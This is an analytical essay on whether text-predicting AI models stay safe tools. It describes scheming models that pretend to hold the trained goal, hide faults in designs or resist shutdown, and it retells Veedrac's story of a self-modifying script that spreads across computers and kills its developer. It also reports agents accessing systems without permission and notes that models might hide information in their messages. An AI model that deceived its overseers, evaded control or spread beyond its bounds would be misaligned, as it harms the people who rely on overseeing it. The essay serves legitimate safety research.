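The 2019 paper calls the paperclip network's strategy deceptive alignment, and many writers now call it scheming. The paper's example is an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will do the task five times, and training can change its goal only after each of the first two attempts. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, training doesn't change its goal, and it can reach B on the remaining three. An agent that knew this would therefore pretend to want A.

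A scheming text predictor would predict ordinary text accurately and be dishonest only when a request mattered. If someone asked for a reactor design, it might hide a fault in the walls. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would have unusual freedom to do this. When it predicts what an imaginary researcher would write, there is no real text to check the prediction against.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, the pessimist, Doomimir, illustrates this worry by imagining people capturing an intelligent alien and making it act in a play. The alien could learn its lines and dance steps perfectly, but the audience would learn very little about what it would do if it became much more intelligent.

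A commenter objected that the metaphor assumes a "homunculus", a small agent inside the network with goals separate from those of its characters. The commenter saw no evidence of one in GPT-4, and no sign that language models had come closer to having one as they improved. The metaphor does seem to assume too much, because the alien had a life and goals before anyone taught it to act, whereas a network starts with random parameters and gets everything else from training. The commenter's observation about the trend is weaker evidence. A network that schemed well would look like a good predictor, and most of the leading models since GPT-4 have had a lot of reward training, so they provide little evidence about the effects of training for prediction alone.

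Another commenter thought that good enough prediction might itself require agency. Suppose a prompt gives the hash of a random password and asks for the password. A person could pay the password's owner to reveal it, so a system that could act in the world might predict the next words better. The reply was that a language model has to give its probabilities immediately, so it has no chance to pay anyone, and training never rewards it for trying. I think the reply is right about training, but some questions need more than calculation, as with the missing measurement in the fusion notebook.

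According to the 2019 paper, scheming has three requirements. The network's goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The network must understand that training is selecting it for something, and have some idea what. It must also expect this pressure to end eventually. Training on fixed text does little to encourage any of this. The network doesn't need a long-term goal to predict the next token, and knowing its own situation doesn't help it predict most documents. However, it learns about long-term goals by predicting text by people who have them. Knowing how developers train networks like itself also helps it predict some documents, such as those about AI companies or those written by earlier models.

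### Is prediction an easy goal to learn?

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason for optimism, which assumes that training favours simple networks. Any network that predicts well already has a detailed model of the world, and using that model to predict the next token takes very little extra information. A network that does what people want also needs information about what people want, which is complicated. A simple hidden goal, such as making paperclips, could therefore be much easier to learn than serving people, but it would have less of an advantage over prediction.

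However, the network also has to learn what it is predicting. Its training text is consistent with many rules, such as "whatever appears on these websites between 2015 and 2022", and these rules give different predictions in new situations. A plain predictor has to contain one of them, while a schemer could instead work out in each case which answer would best serve its goal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the training text in as simple a way as possible.

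In a later online discussion with Hubinger, a critic dismissed most of this argument, seeing no reason why a description of how developers collected web pages should be simpler than a description of how raters scored a model's answers. The critic found it more plausible that pure predictors would be safer because they are more myopic and have less information about their own situation. I agree these are better reasons, since they don't depend on guesses about which descriptions are simple for a neural network.

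Hubinger and the critic also gave some numbers, and it is easy to mix up who estimated what:

| Who | Estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in an older comment | about 30% | Scheming in language models if they were the first route to transformative AI, including models with further training |
| Hubinger, at the start of the exchange | about 1% | A coherent schemer after training on prediction, with at most light post-training |
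| The critic | maybe 5% | Scheming during training on prediction, if that training alone produced a system that could replace all human experts |
| Hubinger, after the critic's objection | about 5% | A correction of his 1%; he had given 5% to 10% in a talk |

So the two ended up with similar estimates for pure prediction, and the 30% was mostly an answer to a different question. These are two people's informal guesses, not based on any measurement.

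The critic's condition, that the network could replace every expert without writing out its reasoning, matters more than the number. Such a network would have to do a great deal of thinking that nobody could read, and a schemer could use that thinking to plan. Many current predictors can't do nearly that much thinking in a single step. The risk of hidden planning is another reason to prompt for a researcher's notebook instead of a finished design. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest relying on long written reasoning, so that no single step is powerful enough to run a dangerous search.

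### Forecasts that make themselves true

A network with no hidden goal could still cause trouble if it tried to improve its score. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow makes itself true. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, people build a machine to predict everything and start to worry that it will make such prophecies.

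Suppose a trusted forecaster announces the risk of a stock market crash. If it announces a low risk, 10%, investors stay calm and the risk really is 10%. If it announces 99%, they panic and the risk really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected log losses differ:

$$-(0.10\ln 0.10+0.90\ln 0.90)\approx 0.33$$

$$-(0.99\ln 0.99+0.01\ln 0.01)\approx 0.06$$

A forecaster that chose its announcement to minimise its loss would announce the crash, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Its record would be excellent, so checking the record would not expose the problem.

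Training on old records doesn't teach a network to cause the crashes it forecasts. If 10% of similar situations in the records ended in a crash, a forecast of 99% has an expected loss of about 4.15, because the forecast can't change the recorded outcomes. But if a company publishes forecasts from several forecasters and keeps whichever one has the lowest loss, it favours a forecaster whose forecasts cause crashes. Rewarding a single network for its score on published forecasts could have the same effect.

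The forum user John_Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that a predictor might not identify itself in its own model of the world. The model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, without anything connecting that machine to the forecast the predictor is calculating. Such a network wouldn't deliberately plan a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the company in the example could still select for forecasters that make such prophecies, because those that happened to announce high risks would score better, whether or not they modeled the reason.

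### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real beliefs, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when the report does affect it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the AI announces a probability $p$, the real probability becomes

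$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are therefore exactly right once announced. But the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 97%, which makes the real probability about 94%. Its expected loss is about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90%. So an AI that minimised its loss would push the bank towards collapse and also exaggerate the danger.

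Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best score. When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small. These rules are impractical because they have to penalise the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They can also still give one accurate forecast a better score than another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so replacing log loss with another scoring rule would not solve the problem in general.

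Changing what training optimises works better. A training program can hold the observed outcomes fixed, adjust the forecast to match them, publish the new forecast, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, procedures like this settle on accurate forecasts without favouring the ones that score best. In the bank example, repeatedly replacing the forecast with the resulting probability leads to 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above. An unlucky first forecast can therefore ruin the bank even though nothing in the process aims to do so. This means live feedback can produce a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy without turning the network into an agent.

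Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is scored only on a few randomly chosen forecasts, which a device hides until the outcome is known so that they cannot influence it. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. But the forecast may be wrong when people do read it. A base model trained on old text is in a similar position, because people wrote that text without having seen any of the model's predictions.

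### Acting to reduce prediction error

According to a more recent argument, prediction can turn into action without any reward. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares language models with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input. The next token corresponds to sensory input, and the training loss to prediction error. In that theory, a person can reduce an error by changing either the prediction or the world. Someone who expects to be holding a glass of water can make the prediction true by picking one up.

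In a 2026 version of the argument, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. A goal is something the system expects to happen, but only because of its own actions. If software carries out whatever a language model writes, a model that predicts it will send an email makes that prediction true. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time when it took a scenario to be an evaluation. On this account, it did so because it was continuing the story that the scenario seemed to set up.

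This may be a good description of some commercial systems, but it gives little reason to fear a base model. During training on fixed text, a network can reduce its error only by changing its predictions, so it gets no practice at changing the world. In the 2026 argument, the change comes mainly from post-training and the software around the model. The argument also doesn't yet explain long-term goals that a system initially predicts it will probably fail to reach. A plain predictor of stories about badly behaved AIs could also have produced the Gemini result.

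### Testing a base model for goals

Few researchers have tested whether base models have goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues proposed several tests, including one for self-fulfilling prophecies. A researcher tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. The researcher then asks again, but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model predicted simpler experiments only when people would follow its answer, it might be choosing forecasts it could make come true.

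Other proposed tests involve asking a model whether it wants money or what it would do if people tried to shut it down. A commenter considered the answers very weak evidence, because they could come from a simulated agent. Prediction errors that consistently pushed towards some result would be better evidence.

The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is close to the test this commenter wanted. The base model, unlike the finished assistant, typically showed no bias towards the assistant's preferred task, which is mild evidence that it was only predicting. But the researchers looked for preferences they knew the assistant had, so they would have missed any others the base model had. A schemer that recognised the test could also have answered 50%. To rule out a schemer, researchers would have to look inside the network and distinguish its own goals from those it represents in order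 to predict people.

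## Does the system stay a tool once people use its output?

Even if researchers looked inside a network and established that it had no goals of its own, it could still write a plan that would be disastrous to carry out. Wentworth's fusion generator was dangerous because its user didn't understand the design. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a plan strong enough to achieve something very hard is likely to be dangerous whoever wrote it.

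### Planning without acting

Yudkowsky argued this in 2021 in written conversations with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) retold part of the exchange for general readers as a dispute about agents. Yudkowsky and Ngo called an agent-like system "consequentialist", a word they used without reference to moral philosophy.

Ngo thought an AI might become extremely good at science before it became dangerous. It might understand physics well enough to answer hard questions without trying to make anything happen. He also raised the possibility of an AI that would make only hypothetical plans, describing what someone could do to reach a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the planning was the dangerous part. If a plan would kill people, it made little difference whether the AI, a person or a few extra lines of software carried it out.

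His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that solves the most important problems has to produce plans with large effects on the world.
2. Such plans work only if something has forecast their consequences, noticed the obstacles and looked for ways around them. A long list of shallow rules soon goes wrong.
3. Developers keep whichever systems produce impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that do this kind of reasoning in general.
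4. Choosing systems by their results doesn't determine which goals the reasoning will serve.

The fourth step is about agents, and it is much weaker when applied to a network that only predicts. The first two steps apply to any source of plans. People can obstruct many ambitious projects by objecting, withdrawing the money or switching off the machine. A search for plans that get past every obstacle may find one that gets past people too, even if nothing in the search is hostile to them.

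A harder goal can make a user more likely to pick a dangerous plan, as an example with invented numbers shows. A predictor writes a million plans, of which 100 try to reach the goal by overriding people, and 50 of those would work. If the goal is easy and one in ten ordinary plans works, there are about 100,000 working ordinary plans, so a user who picks a working plan at random has about one chance in 2,000 of picking a dangerous one. If the goal is hard and only one in 10,000 ordinary plans works, there are about 100 working ordinary plans, and the chance rises to about one in three.

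The result depends on dangerous plans being much more likely to work than ordinary ones. If they worked no more often than the rest, picking a working plan would leave the risk at one in 10,000. A large difference is plausible when the task is to stop every other company from building dangerous AI, the kind of task Yudkowsky had in mind. It is much less plausible when the task is to prove a theorem, since overriding people doesn't make a proof valid. Ngo's hope is therefore most reasonable for problems where success depends on understanding something rather than on getting many people to do what the plan requires.

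A text predictor has a better starting point than a search through all possible plans, because it draws on plans that people would write, and people rarely write plans to override everyone else. This advantage shrinks when a user generates a huge number of plans and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, or writes a prompt that only a superhuman author could plausibly continue.

### A request for paperclips

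After reading a remark in Alexander's review, a writer known as Veedrac wrote *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story about a model that has no goals but still causes a disaster. In the story, a developer has built an excellent text model and has several reasons not to worry about it. The model has no goals, and each pass through the network is worth at most about ten seconds of human thought. It keeps no memories between runs, so its discoveries don't accumulate, and it has no information about the computer it runs on.

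The prompt describes a conversation with a smart, helpful and truthful language model. The developer needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The answer lists two online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, the model outputs a short shell script, a list of commands for a computer's operating system.

The script prompts the model for ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model again for code to carry it out, then runs that code immediately. The developer reads the script, understands it and decides not to run it.

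Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the developer had run the script. It might have crashed, or sent thousands of emails and placed a dozen orders. In the worst version, one run of the model infers from its prompt that it is part of a larger system that ought to be coordinated. Its output suggests measuring the time left and passing this on to later runs. The original script can't do that, so the new code rewrites the script so that later code can change it.

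After more improvements, the programs can survive errors. They spread to other computers using a command they find in the first computer's command history. One branch starts storing its results in a shared database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. The programs around the model now pursue paperclips relentlessly, and the developer dies, even though no single run of the model is any cleverer than before.

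### Which parts of the story hold up

The beginning of Veedrac's story is well argued. To write the script, the model only had to predict what a helpful expert might answer, use the fact that language models can write simple programs, and estimate that this one might work. None of this requires a hidden goal of becoming an agent. Tallinn's 2011 master program had the same structure, but he expected a person to write it, rather than a model answering a question.

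The model in the story isn't quite a pure predictor, though, because its developers tuned it to give plausible, informative and honest answers, and people rated the results. A base model with the same prompt might have continued with another question instead of an answer. Veedrac's point requires only a model that answers well, but the story is a poor guide to how often a base model would answer this way.

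The rest depends on several assumptions, including that the code works. The script in the story would not work. Veedrac points out that it calls a program the model made up. It also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so it would prompt the model for code to carry out a blank suggestion. The misspelling looks like an accident, and it shows how easily such a program breaks.

Another assumption is that the process keeps going. Suppose each script asks for ten ideas, and each idea has a probability $q$ of producing code that successfully launches another such script. The average number of scripts after $k$ generations is

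$$(10q)^k$$

At $q = 5\%$, the process produces about two scripts in total, including the first, and then dies out. At $q = 20\%$, the tenth generation contains about 1,000 scripts on average. If the model became slightly better at programming, the process could therefore go from dying out harmlessly to growing rapidly.

Adding copies of a model does not in itself add ability. A thousand copies with the same misunderstanding of physics would mostly repeat it. Better organisation can help a fixed model, as repeated attempts do when a good checker is available, but the story doesn't explain why these gains would continue until the programs can defeat everyone who tries to stop them. It also assumes that they have enough computing power and that nobody cuts it off in time. Veedrac concedes that an answer this far beyond anything in training is "pure coincidence", since nothing had selected the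 model for giving one.

If the developer declines to run the script, nothing happens. Veedrac acknowledges that this favours the predictor, because an intelligent agent that wanted the script to run would make it hard to refuse. It might hide what the code did, or try again with a more innocent-looking version. A predictor with no goals doesn't react to the refusal, so reading the output is a safeguard as long as the reader understands it.

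But everyone with access has to be equally careful. If 1,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of running such a script, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Veedrac also describes what happens when the developer sets stricter rules. If the model isn't allowed to call itself, its output includes a proposal to call a different model, which the developer could refuse just as they could refuse the original script. If the model is used only for advice on running a factory, it helps to invent self-replicating machines that anyone could turn into a weapon by sending them the wrong instructions. This is Wentworth's problem again. If the model is limited to improving ordinary technology, it makes computers so much better that somebody else soon builds a dangerous AI. Those computers would be just as dangerous if human engineers had designed them, so the argument here is about powerful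 technology in general.

### Why people turn tools into agents

In the story, the developer lost nothing by refusing to run the script, since paperclips could be bought online. A company would lose more by refusing if its competitors were running such scripts successfully. Gwern Branwen made this point in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The word "want" in the title refers to pressures on the people who build and use AI, not to desires in the software.

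The economic half of the argument is that agents do more work because they don't wait for people. Suppose a job takes 200 actions and a system needs two seconds to choose each one. An agent finishes in about seven minutes. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each action, the same job takes ten hours. In fields such as high-speed trading, the opportunity would be gone before anyone could read the first recommendation.

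Companies can shorten the delay from human approval by having the person review each action less carefully. Somebody who has approved 199 harmless actions may approve the 200th without reading it. The system then still looks like a tool because it has an approval button, but the person no longer makes any real decisions.

Branwen also argued that agents would be better at learning and answering questions, because they could choose which data to collect, how long to think about a problem and when to use other software. An idealised experiment shows how much choosing data can help. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to know that temperature to within one degree. An engineer who can choose each test can start at 500 and keep halving the remaining range, which takes ten tests. One who has to learn from published tests at random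 temperatures needs about 2,000 to get the same precision on average.

A model trained on finished text can't run the experiment that would settle its uncertainty, but it can recommend one, and a person can decide whether to run it. A tool can therefore keep most of the advantage of choosing experiments in fields where tests are slow. If ten tests might take months, a few minutes of human thought before each would add very little time. In software, where a test takes seconds, the person would account for nearly all of the time.

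### From scaffolds to reward training

The economic half of Branwen's argument proved largely right. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a scaffold for the model. A user gave AutoGPT a goal, and it prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next command, such as searching the web or saving a file. AutoGPT then ran the command, added the result to the prompt and queried GPT-4 again. By default, it waited for the user to approve each command. Turning on the optional "continuous mode" removed this step and made the tool an agent.

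AutoGPT was popular but not very useful. It often repeated itself or lost track of what it had done. GPT-4, the model it ran on, was trained to predict text and give answers people liked, which gave it little practice at pursuing a goal through hundreds of steps.

Developers later used reward training to give models practice with tools. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the model sees the result before writing the next one. At the end, a program checks the outcome, for example whether the repaired code passes its tests. Training then makes the whole sequence of successful choices more likely. In December 2025, DeepSeek described training its V3.2 model this way, with more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 tasks.

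In AutoGPT, most of the agency came from the loop, which supplied the goal and kept prompting the model for the next step. Long training with tools puts more of the agency in the network itself, which becomes much better at working towards a goal, recovering from failures and choosing text for what it will achieve. This training depends on the consequences of the model's output, because each command affects what the model sees next and whether it receives a reward. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing accessed external computer systems without permission. The incident is weak evidence about pure predictors, because those agents had been trained with rewards.

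The history supports the other half of Branwen's argument less clearly. The large increase in general ability came first from passive prediction, with models trained on text they did not choose. Agents then improved on that ability by learning from their own actions. Predictors turned out to be a very good starting point for agents, much as Barak expected when he compared predictors to forklifts.

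A commenter on *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a 2023 proposal for keeping a predictor under human control, expected people to build agents because agents can divide up problems and don't need help at every step. But the commenter thought an agent built around a predictor would be easier to make safe than any other realistic kind of agent.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, would prefer to avoid general-purpose agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors proposed a Scientist AI that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't act. A few months later, Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

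The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. A question-answering part, which Bengio and his co-authors call an inference machine, uses those theories to estimate how likely any particular statement is. If $D$ is the data and $\theta$ is a possible theory, the probability that an action $a$ will cause harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D)$$

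Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to start a new reactor. A theory with a probability of 95% implies a 0.1% chance that the wall will fail, and a rival theory with a probability of 5% implies a 60% chance. The combined risk is about 3.1%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would report 0.1% and miss nearly all of the risk.

The Scientist AI differs from a text predictor mainly in that it is supposed to estimate how likely a wall is to last, rather than how likely an engineer is to write that it will. It would treat the engineer's report as one piece of evidence. A user could then ask about a fact directly instead of inventing a document whose author would probably know it.

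Bengio and his co-authors suggest using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The agent would not become a tool, but a system with no stake in its success would check its actions.

The 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan, but no working Scientist AI. LawZero would have to show that a network can approximate these probabilities when there are far too many possible theories to check, and that the answers mean what they appear to mean. The question-answering part might instead learn to predict what experts would conclude, like the reporter in the diamond example. A published estimate can also change what people do, so the system might need to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, as the counterfactual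 oracle does.

Even with success on all of these points, somebody could still turn the answerer into an agent using something like Tallinn's master program. With 1,000 possible actions at each of 50 steps, the program would need 50,000 answers, which is not many for a computer. It could use far fewer by first querying the system for the actions worth considering. More accurate answers would make this agent more capable.

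LawZero could refuse questions that seemed part of such a loop, limit how many questions each user could ask, or apply the guardrail to every action that the system's answers helped to choose. These measures would depend on LawZero keeping control of the system. Someone with a copy of the network could remove them all, and making the answers honest would not prevent that.

### Dividing the work into roles

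In 2023, the engineer Eric Drexler described role architectures, which divide a large project into limited tasks instead of relying on one system to be trustworthy in every situation. One model proposes plans, others check them for faults or predict their results, and people choose a plan. Other systems then carry it out in small steps, with a review after each.

The same network could fill several of these roles with different prompts. Each task would start fresh and end when the model delivered its result, so a simulated character would have little chance to pursue a long scheme. Drexler accepts that language models sometimes make serious mistakes, and he wants to arrange the work so that no single proposal, criticism or action can do much damage.

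Small steps are a good defence against faults that appear quickly. If a company spends 5% of its budget on each stage and a review catches every mistake before the next stage begins, one mistake costs at most 5% of the budget. But faults that appear slowly, such as the brittle reactor wall, would pass the early reviews. Some actions, such as publishing a dangerous design, can't be divided into small steps.

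This approach works only if the critics notice faults that the proposer missed, and copies of one network would probably miss many of the same faults. Models that exchange many messages might also start to put information in them that people can't see. Drexler thinks people need to understand the proposed actions and the reasons for them more than the process that produced them. That is reasonable if people can check the plan from the explanation alone, but for a reactor they often couldn't.

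Some programming has started to resemble Drexler's proposal. A reviewer of *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), a series of essays about agents that accept correction, observed that teams of Claude models were writing software, with each model doing a fairly simple task. The reviewer took this as a hint that the world might be moving toward Drexler's proposal, but added that people would still be tempted to give AIs broader goals.

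Dividing work among models doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays a tool. If software combines the results and chooses the next tasks without consulting a person, the system can pursue a goal even though no individual model has one. Drexler therefore has people choose the plan, but Branwen's economic argument applies most strongly to that choice because it is usually the slowest step. Drexler also accepts that careless developers may build dangerous agents even if role architectures work well for everyone else.

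### Putting the predictor inside ordinary software

Predictors may also make it easier to build a system that people can switch off. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, corrigibility is difficult because an AI can't achieve most goals once it is off, so most goals give it a reason to prevent shutdown.

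A predictor with no preferences about anything beyond the next token has no reason to prevent a shutdown. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes building ordinary software with a working off switch and having it consult the predictor only for tasks it can't do itself. The software can check the predictor's answers and limit how it uses them. To prevent a shutdown, the predictor would have to bias its outputs towards that result, and an ideal predictor has no such bias.

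To get useful answers, the proposal combines prompts with labeled training text. Developers would label the text for separate qualities, such as niceness and correctness, and the user would request a level of each. A request for high niceness and low correctness might produce a cheerful paragraph of false claims. A model trained on a single combined reward can make up for a lack of one quality with more of another. Separate labels would force the model to learn the difference between the qualities, while still training it only to predict.

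The proposal assumes that the predictor has no goals, and it includes a way to test this. Researchers would cut real documents in half and have the model write new endings. They would score the real and generated endings by how well each served some possible goal, such as making money for a particular company. If the model's endings consistently scored higher, its predictions might be serving that goal.

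Such a test could easily give the wrong answer. A model that wrote longer endings might score higher on many goals by accident. Nobody can test every goal, and a rare bias would probably escape notice. If a network pursued its goal in one document out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 documents would miss it about 90% of the time. Deliberate concealment would be even harder to detect. The proposal also has an acknowledged gap, because training on old documents doesn't determine what a predictor should do when its own outputs will influence the text it has to predict.

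The proposal came out before the test results were ready. It predicted that small models would show no goals of their own, which would be mildly reassuring. Finding such goals in an existing predictor would matter much more, because many safety plans rely on predictors having none.

Even an ideal predictor could write dangerous instructions if a prompt led it to simulate somebody who would. Switching it off wouldn't undo anything a reader had already done with the text. Scaffolds, the outer programs built around a predictor, are less of an objection here than to Scientist AI, because the proposal expects people to use them. *FAQ*, a later explanation of the same idea, describes predictors without goals as a forgiving foundation for building agents. The safety of the finished system then depends on the scaffold, and somebody could easily write one without the checks.

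*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses predictions to make an agent easier to correct. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent all later changes to its goal without giving up any reward. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores how its choice will affect later predictions. Since the predictions already assume that nobody will change the goal, the agent gains nothing by trying to prevent changes.

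*Corrigibility Transformation* reports that its method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the modified goal in their prompts. An instruction in a prompt is weaker than a trained goal, and a network with hidden goals might ignore the instruction. Even with this method, the agent chooses and carries out its own actions until somebody intervenes, so its user still has to recognise a bad plan in time to stop it.
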